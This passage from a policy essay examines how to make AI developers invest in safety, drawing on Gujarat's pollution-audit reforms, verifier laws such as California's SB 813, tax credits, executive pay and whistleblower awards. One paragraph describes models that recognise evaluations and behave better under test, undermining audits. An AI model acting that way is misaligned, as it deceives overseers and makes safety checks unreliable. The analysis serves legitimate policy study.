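The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't be sure which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no rechecks, and could still win customers by being known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. They estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the engineers might start to collude with the auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

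The regulator approved random assignment, preset fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not put them into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* acknowledges that the new rules contain only part of what the researchers had tested.

### What carries over to AI

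A government could easily copy the random assignment and the central pool. If auditing a frontier developer cost $50 million a year, a levy to audit five of them would have to raise $250 million a year, a twelfth of what the example firm's safety measure costs. A frontier AI developer is harder to understand than a textile mill, so each assignment might need to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest multi-year assignments for financial auditors, who also need time to understand a client's books.

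Gujarat's rechecks are much harder to copy for AI. There, a second engineer could sample the same pipe using the same procedure, and a big difference between the two readings meant that the auditor was probably wrong. There is no agreed way to measure the chance that an AI system will help someone make a virus or escape its developer's control, so two honest evaluators can use different tests and reach different conclusions. If the government paid them for agreeing, each would have a reason to report whatever it expected the other to report. Models also change between visits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update them almost weekly.

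A regulator can still recheck facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether test systems could reach the open internet, and whether the $3 billion measure is fully staffed. It could also test the verifiers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person monitoring reports it. A regulator might give verifiers a model with a deliberately hidden fault. This would show which verifiers are good at finding faults, but not how dangerous the real models are.

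Some models can also recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Gujarat's factories could do something similar, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a manager could run the filters that day. But an AI audit can be misleading even when the developer and the auditor are both honest.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The tests catch 90% of dangerous models and never fail a safe one. If the model passes, the chance of danger falls to about 2%. But if a dangerous model recognises the tests 80% of the time and then behaves well, a pass lowers the chance only to 17%. A failed test is still good evidence of danger. To conclude that a model is safe, an auditor would also need evidence that is harder for the model to influence, such as records of what it did in real use and checks on what it can physically reach.

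Gujarat's regulator also had the power to shut factories down. Better information changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear closure, but had little effect on the rest. An accurate report on a frontier developer would likewise have little effect if the developer faced no consequences for failing the audit.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

Some reformers would let private organisations write the detailed rules as well as audit developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. It then licenses several private regulators, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. Each private regulator works out how to reach the outcomes, sets rules for its clients and inspects those clients. The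 government supervises the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of any that does the job badly.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of private regulation, summarises the case for it. Legislators and agencies understand frontier systems less well than the companies that build them, and any rules set in advance will soon be out of date. A private regulator can be closer to the technology, and competition gives it a reason to find better methods.

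Ball's version is voluntary. The government authorises as many private bodies as it sees fit. A developer can opt in to one of them, which checks that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law would otherwise require. In return, the developer gets protection from tort claims when customers misuse its models. Ball wants these bodies to oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because rules tied to a particular kind of model go out of date quickly. He thinks a private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

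For the example firm's owners, the expected loss from a catastrophe is $1 billion a year, so a shield that preserved the company's whole value after a catastrophe would be worth at most that much to them. If the private body required the $3 billion measure, the firm would opt in only if the shield also saved it at least $2 billion a year in lawsuits over ordinary misuse. A body with demanding standards might therefore have no customers.

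Ball would answer that the realistic alternative in America is very little governance. He aims for "a modicum of order" rather than complete control. That is a reasonable defence of a voluntary scheme where there would otherwise be nothing, but a weaker one of the shield, because the shield removes some of the pressure that tort law already provides.

### Shopping for the easiest verifier

LawAI's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Suppose three verifiers offer equally valuable certificates. One requires a developer to spend $3 billion a year on safety, another $1 billion and the last $100 million. The example firm will pick the last, and the other two will have to relax their standards or lose business. Ball wants private bodies to compete on cost and technical standards, among other things, which could lower standards in this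 way, but he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. One possible safeguard is to cancel the protection of every developer certified by a lax body, which would give developers a reason to avoid bodies with a bad reputation.

Any such penalty depends on the government noticing that a verifier is lax, which it probably could for ordinary harms. If AI agents destroy customers' files ten times a year at one verifier's clients and a hundred times at another's, complaints will reveal the difference. Catastrophes are too rare for this, and their rarity is also why insurers struggle to price them. A lax verifier will be cheaper than a strict one, and both will almost certainly have no catastrophes on their records.

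Supporters of mandatory verification reply that the government would set the standard. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan on this basis. Under the bill, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, would decide how much risk is acceptable. The article compares verification to an independent crash test.

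This would stop verifiers from competing to offer the lowest official standard, but they would still have to judge whether a model meets the standard. A crash test has a fixed speed, a fixed barrier and a dummy full of sensors, so two laboratories will get similar results. Until tests for dangerous AI are that well defined, a verifier can interpret even a strict standard leniently.

The Gujarat reforms deal with this more directly. The government could license private verifiers and let them develop their own methods, but still decide which of them inspects which developer. Developers might object that a verifier could leak their secrets to rivals it also inspects, and there may not yet be enough qualified organisations to assign. Neither problem justifies letting a developer dismiss an inspector who finds something wrong. Confidentiality rules and long assignments would help protect secrets,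 and steady fees might attract more organisations to the work.

### Who should hire the verifier?

LawAI's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. The insurer has to pay the claims, so a verifier working for it would please its client by finding problems.

Supporters reply that insurers need verification first. A Fortune (2026) article supporting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, argues that independent verification would allow an insurance market to develop around frontier AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives some support to this view. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, how they govern them, or whether their claimed safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims.

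Both sides therefore need competent verifiers, and disagree mainly about who should employ them. An insurer is a better employer than the developer when the insurer would have to pay for the loss. But the previous section showed that the $3 billion measure would save the insurer only $10 million a year on a $20 billion policy, so the insurer's verifier would have no reason to insist on it. It makes sense for insurers to hire verifiers to prevent ordinary accidents, and for the government to assign them for catastrophic risks. Insurers could also settle for superficial checks. A LawAI blog post by an employee of a company that sells AI insurance raises the possibility that outside verification will become a box-ticking exercise.

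### What the laws and bills require

California has enacted the most detailed rules for verifiers, but it doesn't require developers to use one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rules into law as SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The LawAI essay, written earlier, describes the bill as a failed attempt to shield developers from lawsuits. The bill has since become law without that shield.

The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gradually removed developers' protection from lawsuits. An early draft made certification by an approved private body a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it.

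Legislators also removed most of the standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June version would have created a commission to publish minimum and more advanced standards. Under the final version, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving independent verification organisations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. An IVO can charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

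That last condition rules out the crudest kind of bribe but leaves the ordinary conflict of interest in place. The example firm can choose a lenient IVO over a strict one that charges the same fee, and hire the lenient one again next year. It can also skip the audit, and would do so if it expected a bad report. This might change if customers came to expect an audit, because refusing one would then look suspicious. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, that she sees the law as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. She also said that safety audits work best when they check against a defined standard.

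Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with state AI law must register and pay an annual fee. Anyone can report misconduct, and a state agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. An early draft would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The enacted version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can still be lenient in the hope of an offer afterwards.

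Connecticut's AI law, as LawAI describes it, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely. This legal reward is smaller than Ball's, so it weakens tort law less but also gives developers less reason to take part.

Only the FRONTIER Act would require verification, and it is still a bill. The largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers.

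| | Must developers use a verifier? | Who pays? | What follows from the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | No | The developer can pay the IVO | Courts can consider it |
| AB 1405, California | No | Auditors pay the state's registration fee | The client receives a signed report |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Usually the developer | Certification helps in court |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, the largest ones | Usually the developer | The IVO reports to federal overseers |

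None of these copies the central feature of the Gujarat experiment, in which someone other than the polluter chose and paid the auditor. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to affecting a developer that would rather not know, because the developer can't avoid an audit and the government receives the result. SB 813 could still be useful as groundwork, because a future law that required audits would need a list of competent auditors, and California will have begun to make one. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office presents the law as California taking the lead because Washington would not. OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

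### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has asked for increasingly strict outside checks. In 2024 it wanted industry, government and academics to develop a testing system by trial and error. By June 2026, according to the Assembly committee, Dario Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for the power to block models that failed, as aviation regulators can with aeroplanes. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

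Under the framework that Anthropic published with his essay, an evaluator would see the developer's full risk report without redactions, have access to its most capable models, and be able to question its staff. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets and national security, but the developer generally couldn't stop it from publishing criticism, even of how the developer behaved during the review. The right to publish criticism is valuable because it lets the public learn about a bad report without waiting for the government to act.

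However, the framework lets the developer choose the evaluator. It bars the evaluator from having a financial interest in the company, which excludes shareholders but doesn't address an evaluator's hope of being hired again.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator can see things that an annual inspection would miss, such as how a company uses a model before release or whether managers overrule a worried engineer. Problems are also harder to hide from an evaluator who is always there. But because the promise is voluntary, a developer can limit what the evaluators see or ask them to leave, even when they have just found something serious.

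Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share its point of view. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others which suggests that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, even if they mean to be honest. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since the same audit firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about a day at a plant on each visit and took readings from an instrument. An evaluator who has to judge an uncertain danger, surrounded by colleagues who think it is small, is under much more pressure. The developers could reduce that pressure by letting an outside body choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and move them to another company every few years.

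## Rewards for safety work, and the incentives of managers and staff

A government can pay developers to do more safety work instead of charging them for doing too little, but it can pay only for work it can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem using the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that such teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, and that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

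### Paying for a test score

Suppose a lab has 100 safety engineers, who can either raise its score on an official safety test or look for dangers that the test doesn't cover. Each kind of work is worth little without the other, so suppose their value to society, in millions of dollars, is the number of engineers on the first task times the number on the second, divided by 25.

| | Engineers on the scored test | Engineers on unscored work | Value to society |
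|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed funding | 50 | 50 | $100 million |
| Small reward for the score | 80 | 20 | $64 million |
| Large reward, which also pays for 50 more engineers | 150 | 0 | Nothing |

In the last row, the lab does 50% more safety work and gets its best score, but society gains nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof covers a more extreme case, in which the worker doesn't mind how she divides her time, so even a tiny reward leads her to spend all of it on the measured task. A lab with its own reasons to do the unscored work would behave more like the lab in the middle row.

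If the score is accurate, their formula for the best reward comes down to:

reward = S − d × U

Here S is the value of one more engineer on scored work, U is the value of one more on unscored work, and d is the number of engineers who leave unscored work for each one who joins scored work. If S is $2 million, U is $3 million and d is one half, the reward should be $0.5 million. If d is one, the formula gives a negative number, so the government should pay nothing. Sometimes the two tasks help each other, as when the records engineers keep for the test also let them investigate strange behaviour. Then d is negative, and the reward should be larger than S.

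Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest two ways to protect work that nobody can measure. An employer can weaken the rewards for competing tasks, or give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. At a frontier developer, safety work competes for attention mainly with the next product, which brings in revenue that is easy to measure. Reducing what managers gain from a fast release might therefore improve safety more than adding a bonus for safety work.

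### A tax credit for safety research

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research. They estimate that labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. The credit would make safety research more profitable without penalising other research, so they think it suits a government that wants to win a race with China. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects.

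The example firm's owners would pay at most $0.5 billion a year to halve the risk of catastrophe. With a credit, they would accept a higher price because the government covers part of it.

| Share of the cost that the credit covers | Most expensive measure the owners would buy |
|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion |
| 25% | $0.67 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion |
| 90% | $5 billion |

The owners would buy the $3 billion measure only with a credit of at least 83%. At 90%, they would buy every measure that is worth its cost to society, because other people bear 90% of the harm. An ordinary research credit is much smaller, so it would mostly pay for cheap measures.

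*Work the firm would have done anyway* could absorb most of the money. Suppose a developer already spends $2 billion a year on safety, and a 25% credit leads it to spend $2.2 billion. The government pays $550 million for $200 million of new work. It could instead credit only spending above the average of the past three years, which would cost $50 million in the first year. But each extra dollar this year raises that average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, so a developer that keeps claiming the credit eventually loses the whole 25 cents through smaller credits. A fixed baseline avoids this, but a fast-growing developer would soon pass it without changing its priorities. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew 12-fold in 2025, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express.

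*Relabelled spending* is the objection that Arbel (2026) takes most seriously in *Catalytic Regulation*. Much research makes a model both safer and more useful, and scores on many safety tests rise simply because a model is more capable. Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. However, a developer can do the same research as before and describe $1 billion of it as safety work, which at 25% saves it $250 million in tax.

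Even an honest developer would have trouble saying how much it spends on safety. Anthropic reported that in one week in July, safety used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, but 12% of the computing power for research done by AI. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus gave no figure for spending on safety research. Arbel (2025), in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, suggests that the tax authority ask for detailed documents and rely on the industry's benchmarks. The documents would help, but relying on benchmarks would bring back the problem of the scored test. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that tax measures need to match specific harms, but "safety research" is a very broad category. A tax credit for a short list of activities, such as securing model weights against theft, would be easier to check but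 would leave out new ideas.

Taking credits back from unsafe developers is a useful addition, but a developer can lose no more than the credits it received. A reckless developer could avoid the threat by never claiming them. The government also has to take the credits back before a catastrophe, because afterwards the company may have nothing left to return.

Arbel cites as a precedent the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for research on rare diseases. Hundreds of new drugs followed. He points out that these companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed how they used it. He thinks AI developers likewise have resources for safety research but use them elsewhere, since OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of its computing power and, by his account, gave it 1% or 2%. The comparison is encouraging, but the Act also gave each new drug seven years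 of protection from competitors, so the results can't be attributed to the tax credit alone. Drugs also differ from safety research in that a regulator can check whether they work before they go on sale.

### Customers, contracts and prizes

The credit for research is one part of what Arbel calls "catalytic regulation", a set of rewards he considers more realistic than mandates in today's Washington. Another part is a tax credit of perhaps 10% for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate. Without the certificate, the example firm would have to charge 10% less to match its certified rivals. If the certificate depended on the $3 billion measure, the firm would adopt the measure as long as its eligible sales were at least $25 billion a year.

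This credit also avoids relabelling, because it doesn't use the firm's own accounts. But it relies heavily on the certificate, which Arbel wants to cover properties such as resistance to deception by the model. Nobody can yet test for that reliably. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. The government would also be subsidising the use of AI, including systems with dangers that the certificate missed.

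Arbel would give priority for government contracts to developers that lead on safety, along with faster security clearances and access to government data. For the example firm to adopt the measure, this priority would have to add $2.5 billion a year to its profits, which at a 20% profit margin requires $12.5 billion a year of extra business. Anthropic's total revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Contracts could more easily lead a developer to adopt cheap safeguards, which an agency that buys AI has its own reasons to require.

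Helping the safer firm can also reduce safety. Jensen (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, finds that subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, but that subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. A plausible reason is that the subsidy makes the race closer, and the developer's rivals respond by cutting corners on safety. A buyer who favours the safest of several similar developers might therefore make AI development less safe.

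For safety techniques that rivals could copy, Arbel suggests patents with compulsory licences at modest fees, so that the inventor would earn something and everyone could use the technique. This directly addresses the public good problem, but a developer may find it hard to prove that a rival is using its method in a private training run.

Arbel's prizes would offer prestige instead of cash, through a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public ranking of labs that solve recognised safety problems. He cites the Baldrige award for business quality, whose benefits one government-commissioned analysis put at 820 times its costs, and a workplace safety programme whose members have about half the usual injury rate for their industries. Neither figure shows that recognition caused much improvement, because well-run companies are more likely to apply. Arbel argues that nobody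 can reliably fake prestige, but developers would work hardest on whatever a public ranking counted. A medal awarded by expert judges would have less of this problem, because they can consider work that no benchmark covers.

### Does outside money replace the developer's own?

Public or charitable funding for safety research might let developers spend less themselves. Suppose a developer would spend $100 million to stop users from tricking its chatbot into giving dangerous advice, because a scandal would drive customers away. If a foundation pays for $40 million of the same work and publishes the results, the developer can cut its own budget to $60 million and be just as safe. If it does, the foundation will have saved the developer $40 million without making the chatbot any safer.

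A tax credit is less likely to have this effect because it makes each further dollar of safety work cheaper for the developer. A grant also adds to total safety work when it pays for something no developer would fund, such as ways to verify a treaty between countries. Funders should therefore be most wary of projects that a developer would probably start within a few months anyway. Nobody seems to have measured how often this displacement happens.

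If outsiders prevent small, visible failures, developers and governments may feel less pressure to prepare for large ones. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, developers had stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. But leaving known faults in place is a poor way to create that pressure, because the faults hurt people and a developer may respond by hiding them. Funding incident reports would preserve the warnings that failures provide without requiring more accidents.

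### What managers gain from a release

The people who make a company's safety decisions have their own money and careers at stake. In 2025 Dario Amodei earned nearly $18 million, mostly in shares and options, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Anthropic says it gives executives most of their target pay as equity that they earn by staying, to align them with long-term shareholder value. NDTV Profit reports that the performance condition for their 2026 awards was that the company's stock-market registration took effect.

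Such pay gives managers a reason to avoid scandals that would hurt the share price, but it also gives them the shareholders' attitude to catastrophe. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports a combined wealth that works out to nearly $29 billion per founder. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each founder almost $290 million. If Anthropic had the example firm's odds, halving the chance of catastrophe would be worth about $14 million a year to each. The founders presumably also care about their families and the rest of humanity, but extra shares don't strengthen those motives.

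Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its prospectus contained 93 pages of risks, including existential ones (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors seemed untroubled, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). One would expect this if most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. Marta Khomyn adds that disclosure works only when investors can price a risk and avoid it, and a global catastrophe would hit them whatever they owned.

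Unlike shareholders in most listed companies, Anthropic's can't easily replace directors who delay a profitable product. Its founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial interest elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi.

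The stock market can still influence the company through its staff. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Suppose an engineer plans to sell $5 million of shares after six months. A release that raised the price by 10% before then would earn him an extra $500,000, and he would lose nothing if the model caused a disaster a year later. Longer holding periods would make staff care more about problems that surface slowly, but would do little about a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, for the same reason that the founders' shares do little.

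### Computing bills that don't stop

The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $252 billion, and thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that Anthropic owes this money "regardless of actual usage". Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, however, that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

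These contracts make a delay more expensive. Suppose a new model would bring the example firm $8 billion a month in revenue and use $6 billion a month of computing. If the firm could cancel the computing, an extra month of testing would cost it $2 billion in lost profit. If it has to pay for the computing anyway, the same month costs it $8 billion. An opinion article in Common Dreams argued before the listing that such commitments, together with quarterly targets, would create a powerful incentive against any pause, even one that the company's safety researchers recommended.

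However, fixed contracts could also help safety work. The Indian Express reports that safety research competes with model development for Anthropic's computing power. During a delay, the firm could run tests at almost no extra cost on computers it has already paid for and would otherwise use to serve customers.

The contracts would be most dangerous if growth stalled. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Owners who are about to lose their company anyway have little reason to protect it. If the example firm's value fell from $1 trillion to $100 billion, halving the chance of catastrophe would be worth only $50 million a year to its owners.

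Anthropic is far from that position. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion more from the share sale, together about three times what it owes over the next year. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the company's improved finances strengthened this resolve. The money makes a delay easier to survive but no cheaper, and the company has dropped a safety pledge before. A regulator could reduce the pressure by requiring computing contracts to allow a pause for safety without penalty. Suppliers would charge more for such contracts, but the developer would have already paid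 for the option to pause by the time it needed to use it.

### Pay tied to safety

Boards could make executives' bonuses depend on safety, but the multitask problem applies here too. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, killing 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, told its shareholders that the year had been its best ever for safety, based on a formula that counted how often people were hurt and how serious the incidents could have been. Its executives received safety bonuses for that year. An AI company that paid managers for fewer reported incidents could also end up paying safety bonuses for a year with a disaster, and would give managers a reason to report fewer incidents.

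Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice suggests weakening rewards for speed. A board could give the final decision on a release to people who earn a fixed salary and own no shares. Anthropic already pays the chair of its trust a fixed annual fee, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but its outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares. People on fixed pay might be too cautious, since they would gain nothing from a useful product. That matters less at a company where nearly everyone else gains from releasing it.

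A clawback lets a company take back pay after something goes wrong. American stock exchanges have required listed companies to have one since 2023, but only for executives' bonuses that depended on financial results the company later had to correct. The rule doesn't cover shares that executives earn by staying at the company. A safety clawback could cover them, but how strongly it deters executives from skipping safeguards would depend on what triggers it. For example, an executive might have $1 billion of pay at risk and be able to skip a safety measure, raising the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points a year. If she loses the pay only after a catastrophe, skipping the measure raises her expected loss by $500,000 a year. Her expected loss is $200 million if she loses the pay whenever an inspector finds that she skipped a promised safeguard, and the chance of that is 20%.

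### Criminal liability for executives

Prison could deter executives who have too much money to fear a fine. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the economist Dean Baker's think tank, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, published an argument for this called *Drunk Driving at BP*. The column compares reckless executives with drunk drivers. The law punishes the drunk drivers it catches for the risk they took, even though most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. The column also blames nine deaths at a Utah coal mine in 2007 on the managers' recklessness, and asks why they didn't face prosecution.

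The comparison is useful because it separates the punishment from the harm. Suppose the example firm's chief executive would go to prison for ten years after a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected sentence is less than four days for each year in the job, and the safety measure would reduce it by less than two days. A one-year sentence for skipping the measure, with a 20% chance of being caught, gives an expected sentence of 73 days.

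However, drunk driving has a legal limit that a breath test can check, whereas a jury judging "recklessness" in AI would have to decide how much testing was enough, which experts disagree about. Careful people might refuse the top jobs, and managers might avoid asking for safety reports that a prosecutor could later use. Under the somewhat clearer definition in the Common Dreams opinion article, executives would be personally liable if they certified a model as safe without due care or overrode safety findings, and neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf. Lying to a regulator or secretly disabling a required safeguard would be clearer still, so those offenses are the best places to start.

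*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, instead proposes treating a model's actions as its company's own, for both civil and criminal liability. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had intent. This would cover cases where an AI system breaks into a computer and no employee meant it to. But a company can't go to prison, so the penalty would still be mainly financial. Courts would also have to decide what an AI system intended, which may be harder than deciding whether a manager was careless.

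### Paying whistleblowers

Regulators can punish hidden misconduct only if someone tells them about it. Employees often know first, but those who speak up can lose their careers and very valuable shares. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel former employees' shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms.

The American securities regulator, the SEC, pays people to take this risk. Under a 2010 law, someone whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By 2024 the programme had paid out more than $2 billion, including one award of nearly $279 million. Those sums show that people come forward, but not how much fraud the programme prevents. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, provides better evidence.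 It found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds it studied in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries.

An AI engineer can already use the SEC's whistleblower programme if a developer deceives its investors about safety. But it would be hard to accuse a developer of hiding the danger if it has warned investors that AI could cause human extinction, and the programme doesn't reward people for reporting a risk that falls only on the public.

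California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't pay them for reporting. A frontier developer can't punish them for telling the authorities or their managers about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed. Other employees who notice the same danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

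The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect a wider group, including contractors. They could report security weaknesses as well as dangers to public safety, even if no specific AI law forbade them. The bill offers no awards for reporting, but someone who lost a job for it could get the job back with twice the lost pay, and companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away.

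Awards on the SEC's model would be too small under today's AI laws. Suppose an engineer thinks a report has a 50% chance of costing her $5 million in shares and a 25% chance of leading to a fine. Considering only money, she would need an award of at least $10 million to report. If the award were 30% of the fine, the fine would have to be at least $33 million, but SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. If legal protection cut her chance of losing the shares to 10%, an award of $2 million would be enough, which is one reason to combine awards with legal protection.

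An award set as a percentage of the fine also tempts people to wait, because the fine may grow as the misconduct gets worse. That delay is tolerable in a case of accounting fraud, but not when a model is unsafe. A fixed award for the first person to report a serious violation would give staff a reason to come forward early. The government could pay 100 such awards of $10 million each for a third of the yearly cost of the example firm's safety measure.

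## Getting an economic design enacted and keeping it in force

Few of the designs described so far have become law, and legislators in New York and California weakened theirs during the legislative process. Economists have had more success with policies for power stations and radio licences, and mixed results with carbon dioxide. Those laws are old enough to show how they passed, whether they worked and how long they lasted.

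### Sulphur dioxide

In the 1980s, sulphur dioxide from American coal-fired power stations fell as acid rain far downwind. Economists proposed limiting total emissions and letting plants trade shares of the limit, whereas regulators would normally have told each plant what equipment to install. Congress adopted the economists' idea in 1990.

The government gave each plant a number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. Suppose one plant can cut a ton for $100 and another for $500. If each has to cut 1,000 tons, together they spend $600,000. If they can trade, the first plant cuts 2,000 tons for $200,000 and sells its spare allowances to the second, and both end up spending less.

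Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, report that the power sector's SO2 emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while electricity from coal rose by 25%. Estimates of the savings range from 15% to 90% of what conventional rules would have cost. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and a plant that exceeded its allowances owed $2,000 for each excess ton, more than seven times the price of an allowance at the 2004 auction. Nearly every plant complied. Schmalensee advised the White House when the law was drafted and Stavins had promoted the idea to Congress, so neither is neutral, but they openly discuss what went wrong.

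The government, rather than economists, set the target. Nobody had credible estimates of the benefits, so it chose a cut large enough to satisfy environmentalists and a campaign promise, but just short of the point where costs would rise steeply. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against costs of at most $2 billion. Over 95% of the benefits came from people breathing cleaner air, which almost nobody had expected. A government can evidently do well with a poor estimate of the harm, though in this case it helped that the benefits were larger than expected.

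Giving the allowances away for free helped the law pass. At the 2004 price, a year's supply was worth about $2.4 billion, which Congress could distribute to win votes. The wider clean air law passed the Senate by 89 to 11 and the House by 401 to 21. The law also helped producers of high-sulphur coal by encouraging plants to install filters instead of switching to cleaner coal. Many plants switched anyway, because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the West cheap to transport. That accounts for about a third of the early cuts in emissions.

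The market lasted less than 20 years. As evidence of the damage to health mounted, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a lower limit, but the law gave it no power to change the limit. It tried to achieve the reduction through a separate rule in 2005, which a court threw out in July 2008. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. The replacement rule restricted trade between states, and by 2012 an allowance cost 56 cents. Emissions stayed low, but other regulations were now keeping them down.

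### Radio spectrum

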